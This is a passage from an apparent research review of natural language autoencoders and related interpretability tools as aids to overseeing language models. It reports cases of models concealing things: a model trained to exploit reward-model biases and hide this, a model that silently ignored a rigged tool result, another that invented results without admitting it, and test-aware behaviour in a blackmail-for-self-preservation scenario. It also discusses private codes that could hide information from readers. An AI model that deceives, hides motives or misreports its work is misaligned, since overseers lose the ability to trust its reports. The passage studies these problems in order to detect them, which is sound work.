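The second experiment avoids the problem with the word "mouse". The system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took an explanation that described even numbers as rewarded, changed "reward" to "penalty", and averaged the resulting difference over five sampled texts. Adding this average at a single token made odd answers much more common than adding a random vector did, and every answer was still a number.

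The edit included nothing about preferring odd numbers, so the change in the model's answers had to depend on how the model uses information about rewards. This is the better evidence that the text captured a belief the model was using. But the setting is fragile. Changing the size of the reward in the prompt changes how often the model answers with an even number, and the experiment doesn't seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

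### Steering a whole chain of reasoning

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) asked whether such edits could change how a model reasons. Reasoning models write long chains of thought, in which many paragraphs begin with "Wait" or "Hmm" and recheck earlier work. Vitenko trained a small NLA for Qwen3-1.7B and used it at paragraph breaks. The last paragraph of each NLA explanation predicts what comes next. A *continue edit* changes this prediction to an ordinary next step, and a *doubt edit* changes it to a recheck.

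Vitenko first tested single edits, adding each one once at a strength of 0.25. The tests covered 200 paragraph breaks before an ordinary paragraph and 200 before a "Wait". The table shows the share of continuations in which the next paragraph began with doubt.

| Position of the break | No vector added | Random vector added | Continue edit added | Doubt edit added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before an ordinary paragraph | 8.8% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 35.1% |
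| Before "Wait" | 96.5% | 94.1% | 74.2% | 96.7% |

Each edit moved the model in the direction its text described, while a random vector of the same length had very little effect. The NLA's FVE was 0.63 on web pages and chats but only 0.30 on reasoning, so its texts missed 70 percent of the variance in the states that Vitenko was editing. The edits could still work because adding a difference to a state preserves the part that the text misses, whereas replacing the state would have discarded most of it.

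VERS averages the continue edits from 35 breaks in one chain of thought into a single direction, then adds that direction at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens. On the 1,319 grade-school problems in the GSM8K test, this cut output length by 45.8 percent and accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. Telling the model to be concise cut length by 34.9 percent with no clear loss of accuracy. On MATH-500, a harder set, VERS cut length by 31.3 percent and accuracy by 3.05 points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by between 3.2 and 7.0 points in models of four sizes, perhaps because the model needs more of its checks there.

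These results are weaker evidence about translation than those in the table. VERS doesn't use the verbalizer or the reconstructor while the model is generating. It adds the same direction whatever the current state is, so it is no longer a put function in the lens sense. It is also four times as strong as the edits in the single-edit test, which Vitenko had kept weak because at higher strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt. Vitenko also didn't test whether the verbalizer's explanations were necessary. Reconstructing two generic sentences, one about continuing and one about rechecking, might have given a similar direction.

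Random vectors at full strength did not shorten the output, so the effect depends on the direction. The direction also shortened output in larger Qwen3 models, up to one with 235 billion parameters, after a linear map was fitted to each. With a strength tuned for each model, it reduced token use by 30 to 35 percent on MATH test problems.

### Arithmetic on activations

Editing means changing the text and looking for a change in the model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction, doing arithmetic on activations and looking at what happened to the text.

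Their first test used word analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". They took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman", and gave the result to a verbalizer trained only on single activations. Across four models and about 30,000 such sums, the target word ("queen" in this example) appeared in 80 to 87 percent of the texts. The word in the position of "king" appeared in 27 to 34 percent, the word in the position of "woman" in 45 to 78 percent, and the subtracted word almost never.

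The verbalizer might have reached "queen" by association with "woman". To check, the researchers kept only the analogies in which the verbalizer never produced the target word from the third word's activation alone. For these analogies, 77 to 82 percent of the texts for the sums still contained the target. On this report's reading, this is a form of the commuting condition, because changing the activations changes the words to match. The test can also detect a private code shared by the verbalizer and its reconstructor, which reconstruction cannot. Such a code would preserve FVE, but the texts would no longer contain the English word "queen".

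The same subtraction can compare two models. Blasi Núñez and colleagues took versions of a model that had been further trained to hide a secret word, ran each version and the original on the same prompt, and verbalized the difference between their activations. They then gave the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B more reinforcement learning, with a bonus for naming the secret. On seven versions not used in this training, the share of texts that named the secret rose from 9.2 to 35.8 percent. The texts rarely named another version's secret, so the NLA had not just learned to list likely words. For Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9 to 10.0 percent.

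The NLA rescales a difference between two activations just as it rescales a single activation, which removes the difference's length. If one round of extra training moves a model's state slightly and another moves it much further in the same direction, the verbalizer receives the same input in both cases. Its text can suggest what changed but not by how much, and Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured the size of the shift separately.

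An NLA can also work less well after its model changes. On prompts that brought out the secret-keeping behavior, FVE hardly fell for the altered versions of Gemma, rose for those of Qwen2.5-7B, and fell by 0.24 to 0.39 for those of Llama-3.3-70B. The original NLA was useless for a version of Qwen that had been heavily trained further on code.

On a broader task, the return path gave no advantage. An AI judge scored, from 1 to 5, how well several methods identified the harmful advice that three altered models had learned to give. NLAs averaged 2.67 and activation oracles 3.18, while an agent that could only chat with the models averaged 1.80. The NLA texts usually opened with a label for the genre and format, such as a blog article with practical tips, and mentioned the subject of the advice only in passing. The judge tended to mistake these recurring labels for the main finding.

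## How far a reader can rely on the text

An overseer who reads an NLA's text usually has the conversation too, and can check some of the text against it. But the conversation can't confirm much of what the overseer wants to know, such as whether the model suspects it is being tested or why it gave a particular answer. How far to trust such claims depends partly on how accurate the text is in cases where people know the truth.

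### Leads that held up

In the simplest tests, a grader sees only the explanation and answers questions whose answers the researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five such tests on NLAs for three Claude models, and scores improved during training, though some gains were small. On one classification test, for example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83 to 86 percent. A language model that read the original input would probably do well on all five tests, so the scores show that the explanations carry information, but not that an NLA is needed to get it.

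The researchers examined five transcripts in which early versions of Opus 4.6 had switched from English to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The NLA's explanations mentioned the coming language well before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case, the prompt contained the word "vodka", but the explanations mentioned Russian before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language, and they then found such examples in the training data. People can accept this finding without trusting the NLA because they can read the faulty examples themselves.

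In another investigation, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and gone back to that answer. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this. The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. That interpretation may be right, but the graph is evidence only about the early calculation.

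The most demanding test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been given a hidden motive. Its makers had trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models (the systems that score a model's answers during training). They had then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide this. An AI agent had to discover why the model behaved oddly. Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without access to the training data. Earlier tools had not reliably allowed this, and sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

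The audit is better evidence that NLAs are useful than that they translate accurately. The NLA began as copies of the altered model, so the verbalizer had learned from the same documents. It may have supplied the idea of reward-model bias from its training when the activation held only a hint of it. The text would then contain something that the activation did not, like the cat's default owner in the symmetric lens, though an auditor might not mind, since the aim was to find out what the model had learned. The results also depended on the layer. An NLA for a layer just before the model's midpoint produced the general idea, while NLAs for a later layer mentioned only individual biases. When agents could search only the pretraining documents, the search worked well without the NLA, and adding the NLA gave no benefit.

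### Claims that the conversation can check

The same kind of text contains many false statements. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI judge check the text's claims about the input against the input. The input supported 64 percent of claims about themes, 28 percent of claims about named entities and 24 percent of claims about specific details, such as quotations. The errors were usually related to the input's subject. For example, for a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

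Lek and colleagues found that in all four NLAs Anthropic released for open models, the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75 percent of the explanations' claims. In one example, the source gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly indicated that the text was about someone's real name, but supplied three wrong ones. Their measure may be too harsh on some claims, because it could count a correct statement about the model's plans as unsupported if the source didn't mention them. Yet a judge who read only these same explanations picked the true continuation from ten candidates about 97 to 99 percent of the time. A few correct words about the topic can be enough to pick the right continuation, even if most of the other claims are wrong.

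Further training does not solve the problem of false claims. Their rate stayed roughly flat as the Claude NLAs were trained. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. The correlation between reconstruction quality (FVE) and a combined index of unsupported claims and writing defects ranged from 0.78 to 0.96.

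In an extreme case, an NLA that started from deliberately false summaries nearly matched its control's FVE, but Denamganaï reports that an AI judge found only 0.7 percent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 percent of the control's. Joint training had raised the NLA's share from 0.08 percent and lowered the control's from 21 percent. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE than either, about 0.61, but its claims were true far more often, although a different judge assessed them.

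The false start's high FVE may come partly from the few true fragments, such as the correct last word, and partly from false claims that vary with the input in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn. If texts about dogs always led to false claims about cats, the reconstructor could use the word "cat" to identify dog texts. The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's own configuration, so the result may not hold for larger NLAs.

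Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly each time, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or order. However, a code made of consistently false claims would survive all three changes, because they preserve the meaning of each claim.

### Choosing which claims to believe

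Anthropic's researchers read the explanations for themes and give more weight to claims that recur. To test this, they ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token also appeared at the earlier ones. Recurring claims were more likely to be true.

Neighboring explanations can repeat the same mistake, though, because nearby activations have much in common and the same verbalizer describes them all. A recurring claim can also be true but unimportant, like the genre labels that the judge in the harmful-advice test mistook for the main finding. Some important facts appear only briefly, so a reader who waits for repetition might dismiss them. In models trained to keep a secret word, Bazzani and Mossing found that explanations mentioned the word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else.

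Another possible check uses the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted one claim at a time from explanations and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the input did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. These differences hold on average but are too noisy for judging a single claim. Šekrst and Geld add that the reconstructor may be responding to how close a claim is to the input rather than whether it is true. On that reading, a false claim on the right subject moves the reconstruction to roughly the right region, and true claims matter more because they are closest.

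### Training for fewer false claims

Several groups have tried to make the texts more accurate. In one such attempt, Flow-NLA, Lek and colleagues give the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation. The table shows the percentage of claims that the source contradicted or didn't support.

| Target model | Anthropic's released NLA | Standard training, repeated by Lek and colleagues | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
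| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3 | 72.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3 | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4 | – | – |

Flow-NLA also produced fewer writing defects and kept most of the gains on prediction tests. But even in its best result, three in five claims are unsupported. Its reward still measures how well the text predicts the activation and doesn't compare the text with the source. Among the released NLAs, the rate of unsupported claims is lower at 27 billion parameters than at 7 billion but no lower at 70 billion, which suggests that larger models help only up to a point.

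For the last 50 steps of training on Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing used an AI judge to reward claims it could verify and penalize those it could refute. Checkable claims became substantially more accurate, and most other test scores did not meaningfully fall, although the NLA became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had added to the activations. When the judge was used throughout training, the texts became vague and full of hedges. Vague claims are harder to refute, so this reward needs to be balanced by an incentive to give specific information.

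In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rebuild the original text from one activation. A separate model then answers questions using only the rebuilt text. The researchers sampled eight attempts for each activation and scored each one on whether it supported correct answers about the gist and the details, and on how well its names and numbers matched the original. They then trained the model to favor high-scoring attempts. For activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the gist score rose to 0.625, against 0.454 for the best earlier method, and the detail score rose from 0.531 to 0.624.

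This stage of training improved the gist score but made the outputs more repetitive. In the version with the best gist score, 37 percent of outputs consisted largely of repeated phrases, up from 1.5 percent before this stage. Another limitation is that the tool is designed to recover the input, which an overseer will often already have.

All these methods change the reader and leave the model alone. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) instead describes training the model so that chosen content is easy to decode from its activations. A new NLA for the altered model, a version of Pythia with only 160 million parameters, stated words from the context correctly at a rate of 0.44, against 0.06 for the unaltered model. But when a simple probe recovered as many words as the verbalizer, about 80 percent of the probe's answers were right, against 44 to 63 percent of the verbalizer's. A larger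 reconstructor, better reconstruction and a direct reward for truth did not close the gap. A probe may therefore be the better instrument if an overseer knows in advance what to look for.

### The right conversation but the wrong account

A text with many errors could still help an overseer if it supported true accounts more than false ones. Denamganaï tested this with about 95 real conversations for each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. An AI model wrote short true accounts of each conversation, about, for example, its topic or what the user did. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims to something not in the conversation. Automated readers given different evidence had to pick out the true account.

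A reader's score is the share of rivals that it ranks below the true account, so guessing gives 0.5. But every rival is an edited copy, and a reader may spot the original without any evidence. To measure this effect, Denamganaï gave each reader evidence from the wrong conversation and called the resulting score the floor. The gain is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the right evidence covers:

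gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

For example, an AI judge that read the Qwen explanations scored 0.615, against a floor of 0.563. It gained 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or about 12 percent. The next table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. In its second column, the rivals are true accounts of other conversations.

| Reader and evidence | Score for picking the right conversation | Gain against close rivals | Gain when the true account is reworded |
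|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge, transcript | 0.970 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| AI judge, NLA text | 0.857 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| The NLA's own reconstructor, NLA text | 0.786 | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemma's reconstructor, NLA text | 0.806 | 18.1% | 7.3% |
| Linear probe, activation | 0.857 | 17.3% | 4.9% |

The NLA's text is a good guide to which conversation an activation came from, but it helps little in rejecting alternatives that are close but wrong. The AI judge did better with the Gemma explanations, gaining about 25 percent, but that was only a quarter of what it achieved with the transcript.

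A reconstructor can act as a reader because it can turn both the NLA's text and a proposed account into activations and compare them. Its gain nearly vanished when Denamganaï reworded the true account, so it had mostly responded to the wording. Swapping reconstructors tests for a private convention, since a partner that shares one should read the text better than an outsider. For Qwen's NLA, the outsider did just as well. For Gemma's, the partner's gain was 12.2 percentage points higher than the outsider's on the original wording, which suggests a private convention. The outsider did better on the reworded accounts, and Denamganaï has no explanation for the reversal. Both NLAs failed on close rivals, so private conventions can't be the main cause of those failures.

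Part of the problem may be that a single activation near the end of a conversation doesn't hold the details in a form that is easy to read, so the verbalizer has to guess them. The linear probe in the table learned to predict a numerical summary of the transcript from the activation, and it did no better than the readers of the text.

Lek and colleagues report a more favorable result on a related question. They took pairs of similar sources with opposite answers, such as the two about who lent whom a book, and had a judge answer a question about one source after reading either its explanation or its partner's. They then compared the probability the judge gave to the right answer in the two cases. Early in joint training, the typical ratio rose from between 2 and 3 to between 3 and 11, so the explanations do gain specific information. But part of this ratio comes from the partner's explanation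 misleading the judge. Each question also concerns one chosen fact, whereas the rivals Denamganaï used could differ in almost any detail.

### What a text can add to a transcript

For facts that the conversation settles, no NLA can provide more information than the conversation does. Denamganaï's proof follows the information from one stage to the next. Let Y be such a fact, T the transcript, h the activation and Z the NLA's text. Someone who knows T has no uncertainty left about Y, so Z cannot reduce it further:

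I(Y; Z | T) = 0

The model computes h from T, using weights that do not depend on the conversation, and the verbalizer writes Z from h alone. Each step can lose information about Y but cannot add any:

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; T) = H(Y)

Suppose Y is a yes/no fact with even odds, which is 1 bit of information. If the activation encodes Y correctly 90 percent of the time, it carries 0.531 bits about Y. If the verbalizer then correctly reports what the activation encodes 80 percent of the time, the text is right about Y 74 percent of the time and carries only 0.173 bits about it.

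The bound concerns the amount of information, so a text can still be easier to use than its source, as Bazzani and Mossing found in one case. They asked Qwen3-8B about a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. It answered more accurately from NLA texts than from the document under almost all of 32 ways of asking. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate with the document alone, which leaves less for an NLA to add. NLA texts may therefore help a weak reader with facts that a stronger one can infer unaided.

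The bound doesn't cover facts about the model's own processing, because two models can read the same transcript and process it differently. Denamganaï tested one such fact, whether a hint had caused a model's answer. The model answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter. If it chose B without a hint but D when the prompt mentioned that a Stanford professor favored D, the hint caused the answer. In the control version, the professor favored B and the model kept B. Both transcripts show a hint followed by the matching letter, so only the run without a hint shows whether the hint caused the answer.

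A reader who knew the correct answers could guess which hints had changed an answer without using the text, because those hints always pointed to wrong options, while the control hints often pointed to right ones. Denamganaï therefore also scored the readers on sets in which every hint was wrong. On every set, the gain from reading the NLA's text was at most 8 percent. None of Qwen's 465 explanations or Gemma's 630 mentioned a hint.

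The activations did contain the information. A linear probe scored 0.73 on one set of questions and 0.72 on another at ranking cases in which the hint caused the answer above the controls (0.5 is chance). It scored 0.84 on questions that the model got wrong without a hint, where knowing the answers gives no advantage. On Gemma, the probe scored higher, at 0.87 and 0.76. The verbalizer therefore left out information that a much simpler tool could find. The experiment covers only the position just before the answer letter, so explanations at other positions might mention the hint.

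Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B in which a black square marked the correct option in 30 questions and a wrong one in the last. Their NLAs' scores stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of their changes to the method helped meaningfully. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under a different prompt. Denamganaï's probe results show that activations can contain more of this information, at least for hints and at that position.

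Some texts reveal facts about the model's processing that its output conceals. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it could not complete because of a broken tool, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. The texts sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the result as fake. Scores on this test varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use it to compare NLAs.

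### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

The most prominent use of NLAs to study a model's processing concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that people are testing it. A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In one such test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In the transcript Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present, the model declined to do so without mentioning any suspicion, but the NLA explanations described the scenario as constructed to manipulate it.

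To measure awareness across many transcripts, the researchers took explanations at 50 random tokens of each response. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if an AI grader found it in any of those explanations. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97 percent of 186 explanations. Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect the belief and checked whether the measurement changed as expected.

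- They compared test transcripts with ordinary use. The measured rate exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any awareness. Among transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the grader flagged 2 of 50, or 4 percent.
- They added a direction to the model's activations, which they had found by comparing a prompt that announced a test with a matched prompt that didn't. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the direction raised measured awareness and subtracting it lowered it.
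- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within noise.

The agreement among three different manipulations is good evidence that the texts track something related to testing. The measured rates are less reliable. With 2 flagged transcripts out of 50, the true rate for that kind of use could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 percent, so a rate just above 5 percent on an evaluation may be noise. Counting a transcript as aware after a single flagged explanation also magnifies small errors. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 percent of explanations, independently, it would flag 39 percent of transcripts.

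The NLA measure also missed known cases of test awareness. On the blackmail evaluation, the model voiced awareness more often than the measure detected it. The measure sampled only fifty tokens from a response thousands of tokens long, but even the explanations right beside the model's own remarks about a test did not mention awareness. Failing to detect awareness is therefore weak evidence that a model does not suspect a test. The researchers recommend the measure only for comparing conditions, not for estimating how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

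Šekrst and Geld object that none of the three manipulations shows that the state is a belief. A state that represents how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, could respond to them in the same way. This objection is strongest for the realism edits, which change how artificial the prompt looks. It is weaker for the added direction, which came from a prompt that announced a test. But such a direction could represent testing as a topic rather than a belief about the present situation. The two flagged Claude Code conversations suggest this possibility, since both were about designing evaluations.

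Separating these readings requires cases where a request looks like a test but the model believes it is real, or the reverse. For example, a real user might paste in an exam question, or a test might look exactly like ordinary work while other evidence reveals that it is a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues included real traffic that their systems had flagged for harmful content or attempts to bypass safeguards, which can resemble a safety test. Measured awareness was low there too, so a suspicious-looking request is not enough by itself to trigger the measure.

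### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld's objection to the awareness tests is part of their broader argument that reconstruction needs only the part of an explanation that identifies a state, not the part that describes what the state does. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas. If a reconstructor recovered only what the two phrases have in common, as they ask us to imagine, both would receive the same score, even though only the first indicates how the model got from Dallas to Austin. If a phrase about a state's role does affect the score, it does so by changing the reconstructed activation, whether or not it describes the role correctly.

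The deletion experiment doesn't answer this argument, because the researchers deleted only claims about the input. The edit from "reward" to "penalty" comes closer to answering it, since it changed which numbers the model chose. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited state influences the choice, but they question whether it is a belief about rewards. It could also represent the task instructions or a tendency toward certain outputs. Their point is sound, though it applies to the word "belief" more than to the practical result. An overseer who can change a model's behavior in a predicted direction has learned something useful about the state, even if it isn't a belief.

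Anthropic's researchers use the texts to generate hypotheses and don't treat reconstruction as proof. They test the hypotheses with other methods, as they did with the training data and the attribution graph. Šekrst and Geld reply that this approach works best for ordinary behavior, where researchers can often check a hypothesis but have the least need to. For evaluation awareness, hidden goals or strategic deception in a deployed model, there may be no independent way to find out the truth. The Haiku 3.5 audit had a known answer only because researchers had planted it.

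One proposal is to report the two parts of an explanation separately, mark untested claims about a state's role as hypotheses, and publish the error rate for claims that people can check. Readers would then treat that rate as the minimum to expect for the remaining claims. This is a sensible starting assumption, but it is not guaranteed, because a verbalizer could be worse at recalling quotations than at describing intentions.

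The NLA makes one of the proposed tests easy to run. A researcher edits only the phrase about the state's role, then reconstructs an activation from each version of the text. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score was never evidence for that phrase. If it does change, the researcher can add the difference to the model's activation and see whether the model behaves as the edited phrase predicts. For example, the researcher might change "the model is deciding to soften bad news" by replacing "soften" with "exaggerate", and the model's next reply should then make the news sound worse.

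## What stays untranslated, and what that does to oversight

A description can be entirely true and still omit the information that determines the model's next action. Suppose that in the twelve-state world a description always reports the cat and the tampering correctly, and that the model sounds an alarm only when the microbe strain is 2. The get function is get(c, t, m) = (c, t), and put replaces those two values and keeps m. This lens satisfies GetPut, PutGet and PutPut, but the description supplies only 2 of the state's 3.585 bits and omits the strain.

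The model sounds the alarm in a third of the states, so before anyone reads the description the uncertainty about its action is

(1/3) log₂ 3 + (2/3) log₂ (3/2) ≈ 0.918 bits

Each of the four possible descriptions fits three states, one per strain, and the alarm sounds in one of the three. The chance of an alarm is still one third after reading, so the overseer has learned 0 of the 0.918 bits. (This example, its variants below and all lens readings of AI systems are original to this report.)

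An answer to "will the model sound the alarm?" would supply all 0.918 bits. But the answer is yes in four states and no in eight, so no put function for it can satisfy PutPut. Here the uninformative description satisfies more of the lens laws than the informative one.

The overseer could at least discover that something is missing. Writing any of the four combinations of cat and tampering into a state never changes whether the alarm sounds. Yet the alarm sounds in some states and not others, so something outside the description must control it.

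### Carried, dropped or hidden

Whether a round trip preserves the strain depends on how the translation handles its residue. A put function can copy the strain from the original state, while a create function fills in a default, such as 0. The description can also encode the strain in its wording, for instance by using three phrasings that mean the same thing to a reader but each stand for a different strain.

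| Fate of the strain | What the reader learns about it | States that come back intact | States in which the model acts as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried along unseen | nothing | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Dropped, with 0 filled in | nothing | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Hidden in the wording | nothing, without the key | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Dropping is the easiest to detect because the reconstruction is visibly worse, but it is also dangerous. Strain 0 never triggers the alarm, so someone who tested the model only on reconstructed states would conclude that it never acts.

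A round trip can be perfect even if some information bypasses the text (carrying) or is encoded in the text in a way readers don't notice (hiding). To rule out carrying, the tester has to withhold the original state from the reconstructor. To look for hiding, the tester has to change the text without changing its meaning for a reader, then check whether the reconstruction gets worse.

### The part that sparse autoencoders miss

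Researchers have studied residue longest in sparse autoencoders. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear map from the original activation could predict about half of the error vector, which is the part the autoencoder leaves unexplained, and more than 90 percent of its length. Larger autoencoders also tended to have high error on the same texts as smaller ones. The error therefore has structure and shouldn't be treated as random noise.

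Allowing more active features shrinks the residual slowly. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) gives residuals for captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, using dictionaries of 8,192 features. For Gemma-3-1B, going from 32 active features to 128 lowered the residual by 27 percent, from 0.277 to 0.201. For the text model F2LLM-4B, the same change lowered it by only 10 percent, from 0.304 to 0.274.

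A theorem in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) suggests one reason why some content stays untranslated. It applies to an activation that has a strong "cue" along one direction and other content spread evenly over many directions. A code that may use only K of k directions recovers the cue easily, but the share of the spread-out content it captures shrinks roughly as K log k / k, which goes to zero if K stays fixed while k grows. With 32 active features and 4,096 directions of Gaussian content, for example, the share is about 7 percent. A sparse code could therefore show an overseer the word that set off a line of thought but miss most of the thought, if the model spreads that thought over many directions.

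The unexplained variance can also understate how many concepts are missing. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. When all the directions were equally common, two types of dictionary, each with 3,200 features, explained about 67 percent of the variance, but only 3 of the true directions had a close match among the features. When some directions were much more common than others, 7 to 9 percent had a close match, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The dictionaries therefore missed nearly all the rare directions, which an overseer may care about most.

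Those activations were artificial, but a trained network can show a gap too. The survey also covers work by Karvonen and colleagues on a transformer trained on chess games, where people know the exact state of the board. Linear probes scored 0.98 at classifying board properties from the activations, so the information was there. The best single features from sparse autoencoders scored 0.48, which means much of the loss came from the translation. Combining several features recovered more, with a score of 0.85 on a related test of rebuilding the board.

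### What happens when the missing part is removed

A sparse autoencoder's errors matter to the extent that they change the model's predictions. In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features. The model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's training computation.

Anthropic's 2025 attribution graphs illustrate both carrying what stays untranslated and dropping it. To build one, researchers replace parts of the network with more interpretable components, then add an "error node" wherever the replacement's output differs from the original. The error nodes, a complement in lens terms, supply whatever the interpretable components lack, so the corrected version reproduces the model exactly on the prompt under study. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues,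 2025) also reports tests of the replacement without error nodes. The largest one, for an 18-layer model, produced the same next token as the original about half the time.

So an exact match between a graph and the model is no evidence that the graph explains the model. According to the survey, part of the causal path from input to output runs through error nodes. The graphs also leave out how the model computes which earlier tokens to attend to, and this omission doesn't appear as an error node.

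Figures for lost behavior also depend on what researchers compare the reconstruction with. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 normally and 3.2 when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. If setting the activation to zero raises the loss to 13, the reconstruction has recovered 98 percent of the difference. If using the average activation raises it only to 5, the same reconstruction has recovered 90 percent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that researchers use both baselines, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

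### What activation-to-text tools leave out

Natural language autoencoders leave 20 to 40 percent of the variance unexplained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say some of the missing information may be "unverbalizable", stored in a form that a language model cannot put into words. For example, a model with an implanted backdoor may be unable to name the trigger even when other tools can detect it. They are unsure how much this limits their method, but it had not been an obstacle in their audits.

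Some omissions occur simply because the activation doesn't contain the fact. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* calls this a *storage gap* and distinguishes it from a *readout gap*, where the activation contains the fact but the text doesn't convey it. For the released Qwen2.5-7B system, the storage gap seems to dominate for specific facts, because a probe recovered them about three times less accurately than it recovered the gist. But in an artificial marketplace scenario, a probe could read certain facts 55 to 72 percent of the time, while the text stated them correctly only 15 to 26 percent of the time.

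A better verbalizer can close a readout gap, but a storage gap requires the overseer to look at other layers or positions, which takes a lot of compute. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering a 10,000-token transcript at one layer takes about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to cover in full. Most of a long transcript therefore stays untranslated because nobody has run the tool on it.

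Other ways of turning activations into text have similar gaps. Denamganaï repeated the test of picking a true account from close rivals, using an activation oracle and the *logit lens*. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an earlier activation and lists the most likely tokens. An AI judge gained 19 percent from the oracle's answers and at most 7 percent from the logit lens, both far less than it gained from the transcript.

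Training the model to move its activations closer to their reconstructions can shrink the residue, and so improve the reconstruction score, by removing information from the model that was missing from the text. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports that, at every strength tested, this training removed content that probes had been able to read, and newly trained probes couldn't recover it either. The model's ability to predict text stayed the same.

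### Named concepts that carry more than their names

A *concept bottleneck model* tries to remove the problem by design. It first makes a prediction for each concept on a list that people have chosen, then bases its answer only on those predictions. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh and colleagues applied this design to grading arthritis from X-rays, using concepts such as bone spurs. A doctor could correct a wrong concept prediction and see the grade change.

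If there are too few concepts for the task, the model is less accurate. Some designs therefore add a *side channel*, a set of unnamed variables that also feed into the answer. In the toy world, the strain would pass through this channel and determine the alarm while the named concepts stayed correct. But the side channel is an explicit part of the design, so researchers can switch it off and measure what changes.

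*Leakage* is harder to see because the extra information travels inside the named concepts. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) demonstrated it with a model that judged whether handwritten digits were odd or even from two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The images showed only other digits, so the right value for both concepts was always no, which can't distinguish odd from even. But the model passed on probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and small differences between those probabilities let it do better than chance.

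Suppose the toy model reports the probability of a cat as 0.97, 0.98 or 0.99 whenever a cat is present, depending on the strain. Anyone who rounds these numbers will always be right about the cat but will lose the strain, which a later stage can still use by sounding the alarm only at 0.99. This leakage can also mislead an overseer who experiments. If the overseer corrects 0.99 to 1.00, the alarm might stop, which would make it look as if the model's level of certainty about the cat had been keeping the alarm on.

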